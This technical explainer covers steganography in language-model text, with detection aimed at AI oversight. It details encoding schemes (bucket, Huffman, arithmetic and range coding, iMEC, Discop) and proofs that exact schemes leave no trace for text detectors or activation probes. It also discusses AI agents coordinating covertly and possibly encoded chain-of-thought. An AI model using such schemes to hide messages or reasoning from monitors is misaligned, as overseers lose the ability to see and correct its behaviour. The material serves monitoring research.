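# Detecting Hidden Messages in Language Model Output: Text Statistics and Model Internals

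## Hidden messages in model text and what a detector can see

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material so that only the intended reader notices it. Steganalysis is the practice of deciding whether material carries a hidden message, whether or not the analyst can read it. Cryptography makes a message unreadable to outsiders, but anyone can see that an encrypted file is encrypted, and that may be enough to give the sender away. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives the example of enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government. Watermarking uses many of the same techniques as steganography to let someone establish a text's owner or origin later, so a watermark has to survive editing but need not be secret.

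Hiding a message in prose has always been difficult because changing a word tends to change the meaning. Language models removed much of that difficulty because they produce fluent text with many acceptable word choices along the way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods for hiding messages in natural-language text and 60 for detecting them. How well a detection method works depends mostly on where the encoding happens and what the detector has access to.

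### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of hidden messaging comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who published it in 1984. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden reads every letter between them and will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted. They therefore have to write letters that look ordinary and hide the plan in some feature of the wording. Simmons's real application was nuclear arms control. According to Anderson, the US and the USSR wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for instance, how many missiles there were but not where they were. Each side therefore had to work out whether the other's equipment could be used to hide forbidden information in the permitted reports.

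The hidden message is called the payload, and its size is usually measured in bits. A letter without a payload is a cover text, and a letter with one is a stego text. The key is a secret that Alice and Bob share and the warden lacks. By convention, the warden knows how the method works in general, so the scheme's security depends entirely on the key. Formally, a scheme consists of three procedures. The first generates the key. The second takes the key, the payload and the conversation so far and produces a stego text. The third takes the key and the stego text and returns the payload.

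Much of the earlier work on language models aimed to help the prisoners. Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki (2017), in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs*, had in mind people who exchange forbidden ideas under an authoritarian regime. In AI safety, the aim is instead to help the warden, who is whoever oversees the AI systems. The prisoners are the systems themselves, or people misusing them. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, worry about AI agents that coordinate through messages on a shared board, and argue that this coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless interaction even when the overseer reads every message.

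### How a language model writes

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number $l_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. The operator chooses the temperature $T$. At $T=1$ the formula uses the network's numbers as they are. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. The sampler, which is ordinary code outside the network, then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The procedure repeats for the next token.

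The number of plausible next tokens varies enormously from one point in a text to another. *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (Dai and Cai, 2019) compares two openings under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "I like your", many next words are plausible ("work", "style", "idea", "game"), and the distribution has an entropy of 11.2 bits. Entropy is the average amount of information gained by learning which token was chosen. After "It is on top", the word "of" is overwhelmingly likely, and the entropy is 0.43 bits. A sender can hide a message by letting secret bits choose among plausible words, since a reader has no grounds for expecting "style" rather than "idea".

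### A two-bit example

The simplest way of doing this is bucket encoding, which Fang and colleagues introduced for neural text generators. Alice and Bob divide the vocabulary at random into groups and give each group a bit pattern. With two bits per token there are four groups, and the table is their key:

| Bits | Some of the tokens in the bucket |
|---|---|
| 00 | am, river, the |
| 01 | attaching, blue, seldom |
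| 10 | an, I, window |
| 11 | NDA, quickly, seven |

Suppose the payload is 1000011011. Alice splits it into pairs: 10, 00, 01, 10, 11. For the first pair, her program sets the probability of every token outside bucket 10 to zero and picks the most likely remaining token, "I". The next pair restricts the choice to bucket 00, which gives "am", and after five steps the text is "I am attaching an NDA". To recover the payload, Bob looks up each word's bits in the table, which doesn't require the model.

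With four buckets, the method carries about 32 bits in an average tweet, compared with 2.8 bits for the best previous Twitter system, which altered existing tweets. However, the text reads less naturally. Fang and colleagues rated "i would rather marry a regular sunday!!" as average in quality, for example. Their 2017 network was weak by later standards, but the secret bits would often force even a better network to use an unlikely word. If "of" had a probability of 0.9 after "It is on top", random secret bits would still select the bucket containing "of" only one time in four. The other three times, the text would continue with a word from the remaining 10 per cent of the probability.

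Dai and Cai give the general rule for a version that samples within the chosen bucket. With $k$ bits per token, a token $s$ in bucket $B$ appears with probability

$$\frac{1}{2^k}\cdot\frac{P(s)}{P(B)}$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability. In other words, tokens keep their proportions inside a bucket, but every bucket ends up with the same total share, however unlikely its contents were. The output matches ordinary sampling only at steps where the model's probability happens to fall evenly across the buckets. Everywhere else there is a discrepancy, which a detector might find.

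Careful senders encrypt the payload before they hide it. Encryption protects the contents if the warden extracts the bits, and it also makes the bits look random. If the warden guesses the bucket table, applies it to a suspicious letter and gets random-looking bits, he may learn very little, because an innocent letter can yield random-looking bits too. Anderson makes the same observation about a related scheme, in which anyone can run the extraction step.

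### Where the encoding happens

In the example, the network was an ordinary text generator, and the sampler, the code that picks tokens, did all the encoding. More refined sampler-based methods don't use buckets. *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding* (2025) describes the usual method, which runs a compression algorithm backwards. The candidate tokens lie end to end on the line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, such as 0.5 for token A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. An ordinary sampler draws a random point on the line and emits the token it lands on. The steganographic sampler instead reads the encrypted payload as a binary fraction. A payload beginning 10111 lies between 0.71875 and 0.75, which is within B's stretch (0.5 to 0.8), so the sampler emits B. It then divides B's stretch according to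 the next distribution and repeats the process. Bob runs the same model on the text he receives, reproduces the same distributions and works out which stretch of the line the tokens identify.

Encrypted bits that behave like coin flips can supply the random points used to choose tokens, so the tokens appear with very nearly the model's own probabilities. Some of these schemes match the probabilities exactly, and for those a mathematical proof shows that the text alone contains no evidence of a hidden message. The payload is also large. On average it equals the sum of the entropies of the model's next-token distributions, so the token after "I like your" can carry many bits and the token after "It is on top" hardly any.

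The encoding can instead be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the network computes. An attacker fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own examples) until it favours tokens from the bucket that matches the next secret bit. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies models of this kind, which leak secrets from their prompts through fluent public text. The victim runs the model with an ordinary sampler, but the fine-tuning has changed the next-token distribution.

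Finally, a model may encode messages because someone instructs it to, or because it learned to in training without anyone designing a code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers induced hidden communication by prompting or fine-tuning, and others in which it arose from training a model against an overseer. A related worry is that a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer, might be useful to the model but opaque to the overseers who read it for signs of trouble. The evidence from studies up to 2025 is mixed. Models could reason in simple codes when instructed to, but did worse as the task became more complex. Anwar and colleagues also reproduce a very oddly worded passage from the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and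 leave open whether it is encoded reasoning or a harmless quirk.

The line between these last two cases is blurry, since both may involve fine-tuning. They differ in practice because a malicious fine-tuner starts from a written code, which a defender can hope to reconstruct, while a habit that emerged in training may have no written code.

### What the detector may inspect

The detector has at least the text. Yan and colleagues define linguistic steganalysis with only the text available. A function scores a single text, and the analyst flags it if the score passes a threshold. The analyst has no original to compare it with and no payload to examine.

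A detector who also has the prompt and a copy of the model can recompute the next-token distribution at every step and check how likely each chosen token was. This is hard to do exactly, because the same string can often split into tokens in more than one way, and hosted models do not always give identical probabilities for identical prompts. Both problems also affect the receiver, and a fair share of the engineering in the field goes into dealing with them. If the attacker has fine-tuned the model, a copy of the fine-tuned model will make the stego text look normal because it includes the attacker's changes. The detector needs the original model to see how the text departs from what that model would normally produce.

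There may be no suitable original to compare encoded reasoning against. Anwar and colleagues point out that defining what benign chains of thought look like is circular, because it requires already knowing which ones are benign. Normal reasoning also differs a good deal between models and training methods, so a standard taken from one may not suit another.

Access to the weights allows the detector to look at activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, layer by layer, while it processes a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Westphal and colleagues fine-tuned, each token has a list of 4,096 such numbers after each of 32 layers. No single number usually means much to a human reader, so researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the list. A linear probe multiplies each activation $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

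$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from examples with known answers (such as whether the secret's first letter was "a"), fits the weights and the constant $b$ on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. Success shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. If the secret is in the prompt, even a perfectly honest model's activations would probably contain some trace of it, so a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison.

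Activations can help a detector only when the network itself encodes the message. A model fine-tuned to spell out a secret must compute which bit comes next, and that computation passes through its activations, although a linear probe may not be able to read it. If the sampler does the encoding, the network's activations are identical to those it would produce if ordinary sampling had chosen the same tokens, so a probe gets no information beyond what the text and prompt already provide. An investigator would do better to examine the sampling code or the source of its random numbers.

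Anwar and colleagues add the receiver's behaviour to the list. People and models usually hide messages for a purpose, so the receiver eventually has to act on what he has read, as Bob must if he and Alice are to escape. An auditor can therefore compare how much the text helps the suspected receiver with how much it helps a trusted agent of similar ability who lacks the key. This can work even if the text is statistically perfect, provided the auditor knows who the receiver is and can test it on a task where the hidden information affects performance.

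### Detecting, reading and destroying

A warden who suspects a letter may want to detect a hidden payload, read it, or keep it from arriving. Westphal and colleagues stress that a defender can detect a channel without being able to recover anything from it. They still value recovery as evidence, because a recovered secret is direct proof that information got out, while an unusual statistic may have an innocent cause such as harmless fine-tuning.

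A warden can destroy hidden messages without detecting or reading them, by altering every message in the same way. Anderson calls a warden who only watches passive, and one who alters the messages active. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. They deleted lovers' X's, shifted the hands of watches and rephrased telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original wording carried a hidden message.

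The obvious counterpart for model text is to paraphrase everything, but how much of a hidden message this destroys depends on the scheme. In the two-bit example, replacing one word damages at most the two bits it carried. In the scheme that reads the payload as a fraction, Bob reruns the model on the text he receives, so one altered word can change the distributions he computes from that point on and garble the rest of the message. Dai and Cai concede that even injected typing errors would defeat the systems they study. Later schemes add error correction or hide the payload in features that survive rewording. Paraphrasing everything also doesn't tell an overseer whether the text contained a hidden message.

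### Measuring a detector's errors

Nearly all detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. The true-positive rate is the share of stego texts that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either, so neither is informative without the other.

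Suppose three stego texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches two of the three stego texts and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones. At 0.8, it flags no clean text but catches only one stego text. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stego text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the stego text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

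This number depends heavily on which texts count as clean. If the clean texts are human writing and the stego texts come from a model, a detector can score well by recognising machine prose, even if it can't detect hidden messages at all. A fair comparison uses ordinary samples from the same model on the same prompts as the clean texts. In that comparison, if a scheme reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, any detector that has only the text and a copy of the model, without the key, will have an AUROC of 0.5.

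## Mathematical limits: when a hidden message leaves no trace

Many hiding schemes match the model's probabilities only approximately, and the size of the mismatch determines how much text a warden would need to detect a hidden message. Researchers still measure this mismatch using definitions that information theorists and cryptographers developed long before language models could produce text good enough to hide messages in.

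### Measuring the difference between clean and stego text

Suppose the warden knows, for every possible letter $x$, the probability $P(x)$ that ordinary sampling produces it and the probability $Q(x)$ that a sender with a payload produces it. The ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ measures how strongly the letter points to a hidden message. If the ratio is 3, the warden should triple his prior odds that there is one. The ratios for individual tokens multiply over a text, so it is easier to add their logarithms.

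The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of this logarithm over the letters that the hiding sender produces:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

$D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Reversing the order gives $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, the average evidence a clean letter provides that it is clean, which is usually a different number.

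Christian Cachin proposed the KL divergence as a measure of steganographic security in 1998. His definition, as given in a survey by Yan and colleagues, puts the clean distribution first, and a scheme is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) puts the stego distribution first, as does the formula above. Both versions are zero in the same cases, so the order doesn't affect whether a scheme is perfectly secure, but it does matter when comparing the figures for imperfect schemes.

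When the divergence is zero, clean and stego letters have the same distribution, so no text test can tell them apart better than chance. Every detector is a rule about which letters to flag, and any such rule flags both kinds at the same rate. Its true-positive rate therefore equals its false-positive rate at every threshold.

### A worked example

Take a toy model that gives three tokens, A, B and C, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every step. The sender uses a Huffman code, a standard compression code that gives common symbols shorter bit patterns. A random payload continues with 0 half of the time, with 10 a quarter of the time and with 11 a quarter of the time, and these are the frequencies with which the tokens now appear:

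| Token | Model's probability | Bit pattern | Probability with the code | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.182 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.25 | −0.182 |
| C | 0.1 | 11 | 0.25 | +0.916 |

Every A or B is slight evidence of innocence, and every C is stronger evidence of a hidden message. The average over stego text is

$$0.5(-0.182)+0.25(-0.182)+0.25(0.916)\approx 0.092\ \text{nats per token.}$$

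With the distributions in Cachin's order, the figure is 0.072. Fifty tokens of a typical stego text provide about 4.6 nats of evidence. Since $e^{4.6}\approx 100$, a warden who started at even odds should then put the odds of a hidden message near 100 to 1.

In this example, the best possible test counts the Cs. On average, a 50-token clean text contains five and a stego text of the same length contains 12 or 13. Individual texts vary around these averages, so the test makes mistakes. A warden who flags every text with nine or more Cs catches about 91 per cent of the stego texts and wrongly flags about 6 per cent of the clean ones.

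As with bucket encoding, the damage is much worse at steps where the model is nearly certain. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives an example where "coli" is by far the most likely next token. A Huffman code assigns even such a token at least one bit, so random payload bits select it at most half the time. If the model had given "coli" a probability of 0.97 and a single alternative the remaining 0.03, that step would yield about 1.08 nats on average, more than eleven steps of the toy example combined.

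An exact scheme for the toy model picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and emits A if it is below 0.6, B if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and C if it is higher. Each token then appears with the probability the model gives it, so every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0. The warden's odds therefore stay the same no matter how many tokens the warden reads.

### The best accuracy any detector can reach

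For schemes that fall between these two, Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a ceiling on accuracy. It uses the total variation distance, $V$, which is the largest gap between true-positive and false-positive rates that any detector can achieve. If half of the texts are stego, the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12V$. Pinsker's inequality states that $V$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, with $D$ in nats, so

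$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}$$

The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If a scheme adds an average of 0.001 nats per token, then after 100 tokens $D$ is 0.1, $\sqrt{D/2}$ is about 0.224, and no detector can be right more than about 61 per cent of the time. This limit applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model, and most real detectors will do worse.

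The ceiling rises with the square root of the length. At the same leakage, it is about 72 per cent after 400 tokens and reaches 100 per cent after 2,000, where it no longer limits detection. The tokens can come from several texts. A warden with 200 letters of 100 tokens each from one suspect, all carrying payloads, has 20 nats of evidence, which corresponds to typical odds of several hundred million to one. A leak that is harmless in one message can therefore expose a sender who writes often, provided the warden knows which letters to pool and has an accurate copy of the model.

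### Why encrypted bits can replace random numbers

Encrypted bits can replace the sampler's random numbers because they look like fair coin flips, and a run of fair coin flips is a uniform random number written in binary. The first flip decides which half of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the number, the second decides which quarter, and so on. An outsider therefore cannot tell a sampler that reads encrypted bits from an ordinary one. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this message-driven sampling in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*.

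The text is random only to someone without the key. An overseer who controls the sampler and records its seed has a better chance of detecting a hidden message, because he can replay the generation and compare the output with the original text.

The bits also have to be new each time. In the simplest version of the scheme, the same encrypted payload after the same opening produces the same text. Each copy alone would be a normal sample, but ordinary sampling would almost never produce the same long passage twice, so a warden who saw both copies would know something was wrong. Yan and Murawaki repeat a warning from the paper on Meteor, an earlier scheme, that reusing random numbers can create detectable patterns. Their own method mixes in a new number from a shared generator at every step.

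### Wardens with limited computing power

A short key can't produce an unlimited supply of truly random bits, so software uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a long sequence that looks random. A warden with unlimited time could try every possible key and check whether one turned a long series of letters into a readable plan, which means the divergence is not strictly zero against him.

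Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn published a definition in 2002 that allows for this, and Stefan Katzenbeisser and Fabien Petitcolas proposed one independently. Qi and colleagues set it out as a game. The adversary $\mathcal A$ is any program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the key length $\kappa$. It sends requests to a system that contains either the steganographic encoder or an ordinary sampler, and it has to guess which. It may choose the conversation history in each request, and even the message to hide. The scheme is secure if

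$$\bigl|\Pr[\mathcal A\text{ answers "encoder"}\mid\text{encoder}]-\Pr[\mathcal A\text{ answers "encoder"}\mid\text{sampler}]\bigr|<\operatorname{negl}(\kappa)$$

where $\operatorname{negl}(\kappa)$ stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $\kappa$. An advantage of $2^{-\kappa}$ would qualify, and one of 0.1 per cent that stayed put as the key grew would not.

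Proofs of this kind work by reduction. Anyone with a detector that beats guessing could use it to tell the generator's output from true randomness, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for a good generator. Nobody has proved this from first principles, but detecting such a scheme from text alone would amount to breaking the underlying cryptography, so building such a detector is a poor goal for a safety team.

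### From approximate to exact schemes

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought the divergence much closer to zero with arithmetic coding, which treats the payload as a binary fraction. They gave a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first three sentences of news articles and encoded random messages in the next sentence. At rates between 1 and 5 bits per word, the divergence from the model was lower than with bucket encoding or Huffman coding. When they used the model's full distribution, the divergence was only $4\times10^{-8}$ nats.

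The remaining error came from rounding. Arithmetic coding works with binary fractions of limited length, so it can produce only certain probabilities. Suppose that only three payload bits are available to choose among the toy model's tokens. They can specify eight positions on the line, from 0 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8. Five of these fall in A's stretch, three in B's and none in C's, so C never appears. Using more bits reduces the error, but the number of usable positions shrinks again as the coder narrows its interval.

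Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, tried grouping instead. Their method, adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), sorts the vocabulary into groups of nearly equal probability at every step, lets the payload choose a group and samples a token within it. If there are $u$ groups with total probabilities $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_u$, the divergence from the model, in Cachin's order, is

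$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{u}\eta_i\ln(u\,\eta_i)$$

which is zero only if all the groups have exactly the same probability. Putting A in one group of the toy model and B and C in the other gives totals of 0.6 and 0.4 and a divergence of about 0.020 nats. ADG would decline to hide anything at such a step, because it makes only one group when the likeliest token has a probability above one half. Even with thousands of tokens to arrange, the groups seldom balance perfectly, and the best arrangement takes too long to find. Zhang and colleagues concede that the groups may not be exactly equal and settle for a quick approximation, so the proof in their title covers an ideal version of the method rather than the one they ran.

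Meteor, which Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues published the same year, is designed to be secure in Hopper's sense. It resembles arithmetic coding but handles each token separately instead of carrying a narrowed interval over to the next, so it leaves some of the entropy unused. It also still has to round probabilities.

Exactness came from a different way of looking at the problem. In 2023 Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling, which is a joint probability table for messages and texts whose totals match both original distributions. This is a coupling for one hidden bit and the toy model:

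| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The bottom row is the model's distribution, so the tokens provide no evidence of a payload. The receiver can still infer that the bit is 1 if the token is B or C, and that it is 0 with a probability of five in six if the token is A. The method, iMEC, searches for tables that make each token as informative as possible about the payload, and accumulates information over many tokens. It is slow and sometimes decodes a bit incorrectly.

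Discop (2023), by Jinyang Ding and colleagues, makes several copies of the model's distribution by shifting it around the line. The payload determines which copy the sender samples from, using a random number shared with the receiver. Every copy gives each token the same probability as the model does. If two copies lead to the same token, the receiver can't tell them apart, so the sender hides fewer bits at that step. SparSamp (2025), by Yaofei Wang and colleagues, has a related problem and reduces it by spacing out the numbers that stand for different messages.

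The range coding scheme that Yan and Murawaki published in 2026 treats the entire payload as one large whole number. Used directly, this has the same rounding fault as arithmetic coding. For a 16-bit message and a token with a probability of 0.65, the token's part of the interval runs from 0 to 42,598.4 on a scale of 65,536. It contains 42,599 whole numbers, so the token is selected slightly too often. Yan and Murawaki correct this by moving the number a fresh random distance at every step, wrapping round at the ends of the current interval. The number is then equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, wherever it began, so each token's chance of selection is its share of the interval, which is the model's own probability. The receiver knows the distances and can undo the moves in reverse order.

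The table combines the survey's assessment of each scheme with the figures Yan and Murawaki report for GPT-2. The last column gives the payload as a share of the entropy in the model's distributions.

| Scheme | Leaves the distribution unchanged, according to the survey? | Average divergence, bits per token | Share of entropy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | not in the comparison | 0.00195 | 99.8% |
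| ADG | no | 0.00016 | 81.6% |
| Meteor (unsorted) | no | 0.0422 | 72.0% |
| iMEC | yes | 0 | 71.4% |
| Discop (sorted) | yes | 0 | 95.2% |
| SparSamp | yes | 0 | 96.8% |
| Range coding with rotation | yes | 0 | 100.0% |

The zeros come from proofs about the algorithms. Yan and Murawaki also tested range-coded text on trained classifiers, which scored about 50 per cent, and on three people, who correctly separated it from ordinary samples 47 to 51 per cent of the time. A correct implementation should produce these results, so they are best read as a check on the code. Two of the survey's four authors designed the range coding scheme, but the proof for its token probabilities is short enough for a reader to check.

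The non-zero figures depend considerably on the implementation. Arithmetic coding's 0.00195 bits is tens of thousands of times the divergence that Ziegler and colleagues reported for the same method on a different size of GPT-2. Researchers also disagree about whether Meteor alters the model's probabilities. Qi and colleagues list it among the schemes that don't, while Yan and Murawaki measured more distortion from it than from any other scheme they ran and attribute it to limited precision. Detector developers should therefore measure the specific implementation rather than rely on the scheme's name.

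Pinsker's inequality converts these figures into a rough upper limit on a warden's accuracy. After 100 tokens, the limit is about 54 per cent for ADG and 63 per cent for arithmetic coding. For Meteor the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it sets no limit. A scheme can reach zero divergence without giving up payload, since the range coder uses practically all of the available entropy and carries about 5.9 bits per token, enough to fit a 128-bit key in 22 tokens of GPT-2 text.

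### Why activations add nothing when the sampler encodes

Yan and colleagues observe that most methods based on language models access the model only through its next-token distribution. For these methods, a short derivation shows why a probe provides no information beyond what the prompt and the text already contain.

Let $H$ record whether the sampler is hiding a message, $X$ the prompt, $Y$ the tokens and $A$ the activations. The network computes $A$ from $X$ and $Y$ alone, and its weights are the same in either case, so any influence of $H$ on $A$ has to pass through the text:

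$$H\;\rightarrow\;(X,Y)\;\rightarrow\;A$$

The data-processing inequality says that processing data can't increase the divergence between two distributions. Activations are computed from the prompt and the text, so the divergence between clean and stego activations is at most the divergence between clean and stego texts, taken together with their prompts. The exact case can also be shown without the theorem. If a probe could recognise stego text from activations, anyone with a copy of the model could turn it into a test on the text by running the prompt and tokens through the network and applying the probe. When the scheme is exact, no such test can beat guessing, so the probe can't either.

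This follows from how the schemes work, so it needs no experiment, though its premises have to hold in the case at hand. Probes can still be useful against approximate schemes. Activations may be easier to work with than raw words, and a probe might well outperform a poor text classifier. But both face the same limit, so at a total divergence of 0.1 nats, a probe can't exceed 61 per cent accuracy either.

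This argument does not protect the sender if the prompt contains the secret or an instruction to encode one. The activations then reflect that input, and a probe may detect it even if the visible reply looks normal. The data-processing inequality still holds, but the detector is using a difference in $X$ that is absent when the sampler gets the payload separately. An overseer who can read the prompt might find the instruction without a probe, unless its wording disguises it.

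It fails completely if someone has changed the weights. A fine-tuned network computes its activations differently from the original, so $H$ affects $A$ directly as well as through the text. In principle, such a network could favour the tokens that carry the secret and still produce text that, across many different secrets, looks like ordinary output of the original model. Its internal computation and next-token distributions would still differ from the original's, and someone with access to the network could look for those differences.

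An investigator could look at computing time as well as the sampling code and its source of random numbers. By Yan and Murawaki's figures for GPT-2, range coding produced roughly 260 tokens a second and iMEC fewer than seven. Proofs about the distribution of texts don't cover what someone could learn by timing the machine.

### What the proofs assume about ordinary text

All these results compare stego text with samples from a particular model at particular settings. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the gap between the model and natural language from the distortion that the hiding method adds. Yan and Murawaki put the same point as an inequality between total variation distances:

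$$V(\text{real traffic},\text{stego})\le V(\text{real traffic},\text{model})+V(\text{model},\text{stego})$$

An exact scheme makes the last term zero but does not change the gap between real traffic and the model. If the warden expects Alice to write her own letters, any sign of machine writing is suspicious, whether or not the letter carries a payload.

Ziegler and colleagues found this gap in their experiments. They asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether a generated sentence was a likely continuation of a news article. Their method matched the model most closely at about 4 bits per word, but people accepted its sentences as readily as human ones only at 1 bit per word, with the temperature lowered to 0.4. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so the gap is smaller but still exists. The proofs apply most directly where everyone expects model output, such as in chatbot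 replies or messages between AI agents.

Mismatched settings can also expose the sender. If other users run a model at temperature 0.7 and the sender encodes at 1.0, the sender's texts will contain too many unlikely words, even though the scheme is exact at 1.0. The sender and receiver also have to agree on the model, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the key, the generator and the opening context. Yan and colleagues point out that changing the prompt from message to message requires another channel to coordinate the changes, and a warden may notice that channel even if the text is flawless.

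The end of a text is another weak point, because a proof about each next token doesn't automatically cover when the text stops. An ordinary reply ends when the model produces an end marker, but according to the survey, current experiments usually stop as soon as the payload runs out, which can leave a sentence unfinished. In their proof of computational security, Yan and Murawaki compare stego text with ordinary text of the same length, and they argue only informally that the stopping rule introduces no bias. Their classifier experiments also used pairs of equal length, so the classifiers could not have used length to identify stego text. A test for abrupt endings might catch a careless implementation of a scheme even if its token choices are perfect.

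Theoretical exactness also assumes exact arithmetic. Yan and Murawaki had to use a high-precision number library because the usual precision of neural-network software could cause errors or wrong extractions. The receiver may also recover the wrong message if his hardware computes slightly different probabilities from the sender's. That harms the prisoners but doesn't necessarily help the warden, because the text can still be a perfect sample from the sender's copy of the model.

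### Tokenisation mismatch

The sender's program chooses tokens, but the receiver gets a string of characters. Qi and colleagues give the example of a sender emitting "any" followed by "thing". The receiver sees "anything", which many models also have as a single token. The receiver's tokenizer may pick that token instead, which can garble the rest of the message just as an altered word would. Qi and colleagues stress that simply adding error-correcting codes doesn't help.

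The mismatch alone doesn't help a detector, because if the tokens have exactly the right distribution, so do the strings they spell, again by the data-processing inequality. The repairs cause the trouble for the sender.

In 2022, Jumon Nozaki and Yugo Murawaki proposed a method that removes, at every step, any candidate token whose spelling is the beginning of another candidate's. If "anything" is a candidate, "any" is removed, so the receiver can split the text into tokens in only one way. But an ordinary sampler would sometimes have chosen "any". If its probability was 0.1, removing it makes each remaining token $1/0.9$ times as likely as before. The divergence, with the stego distribution first, is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105 nats, which is more evidence from one step than the Huffman code left in the toy example. In Cachin's order, the divergence is infinite, because a single appearance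 of the removed token would prove that this scheme had not produced the text. A later method by Ruiyi Yan and colleagues (2023) chooses which tokens to remove so that as much probability as possible is kept, which reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

SyncPool, introduced by Qi and colleagues, keeps every token. It groups tokens that could be confused with one another into pools, and the payload determines which pool is selected, according to the pools' total probabilities. A shared random number, which carries no payload, then determines the token within the pool. If "any" has a probability of 0.1 and "anything" 0.05, their pool has a probability of 0.15, and "any" is picked two thirds of the time when that pool is selected. Its overall probability is therefore $0.15\times\tfrac23=0.1$, the same as before. The receiver only needs to identify the pool from the text and can then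 use the shared number to recover the token.

SyncPool reduces the payload because choices within a pool no longer carry any of it. According to the survey, its capacity drops to zero if it has to work over the entire vocabulary, presumably because very short tokens begin so many others that all tokens end up in one pool. A sender can keep only the most likely tokens, but that changes the distribution unless ordinary users of the model truncate it in the same way. ReTokSync (2026), also covered in the survey, preserves the distribution and makes corrections when an ambiguity occurs, but it can't guarantee that every message arrives correctly. A sender who can tolerate an occasional garbled message may therefore avoid the distortion that the older repairs introduced.

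## Perplexity and likelihood tests on a single text

The simplest statistical test for a hidden message measures how improbable the suspicious text is under a language model. The detector needs only the text and a model to score it with, not the key or the activations. The test catches crude hiding schemes because they force the sender to use words that ordinary sampling would seldom produce. It works mainly against encoding in the sampler.

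### Scoring a text

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has about 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ after a prompt $c$,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

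A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options.

The warden computes the perplexity of the suspicious letter and of many clean texts of the same kind and about the same length. He then sets a threshold, for instance the value that only 5 per cent of the clean texts exceed, and flags the letter if its perplexity is higher. Length matters because the opening tokens of a text are harder to predict than later ones and make up more of the average in a short text, so short texts tend to have higher perplexity.

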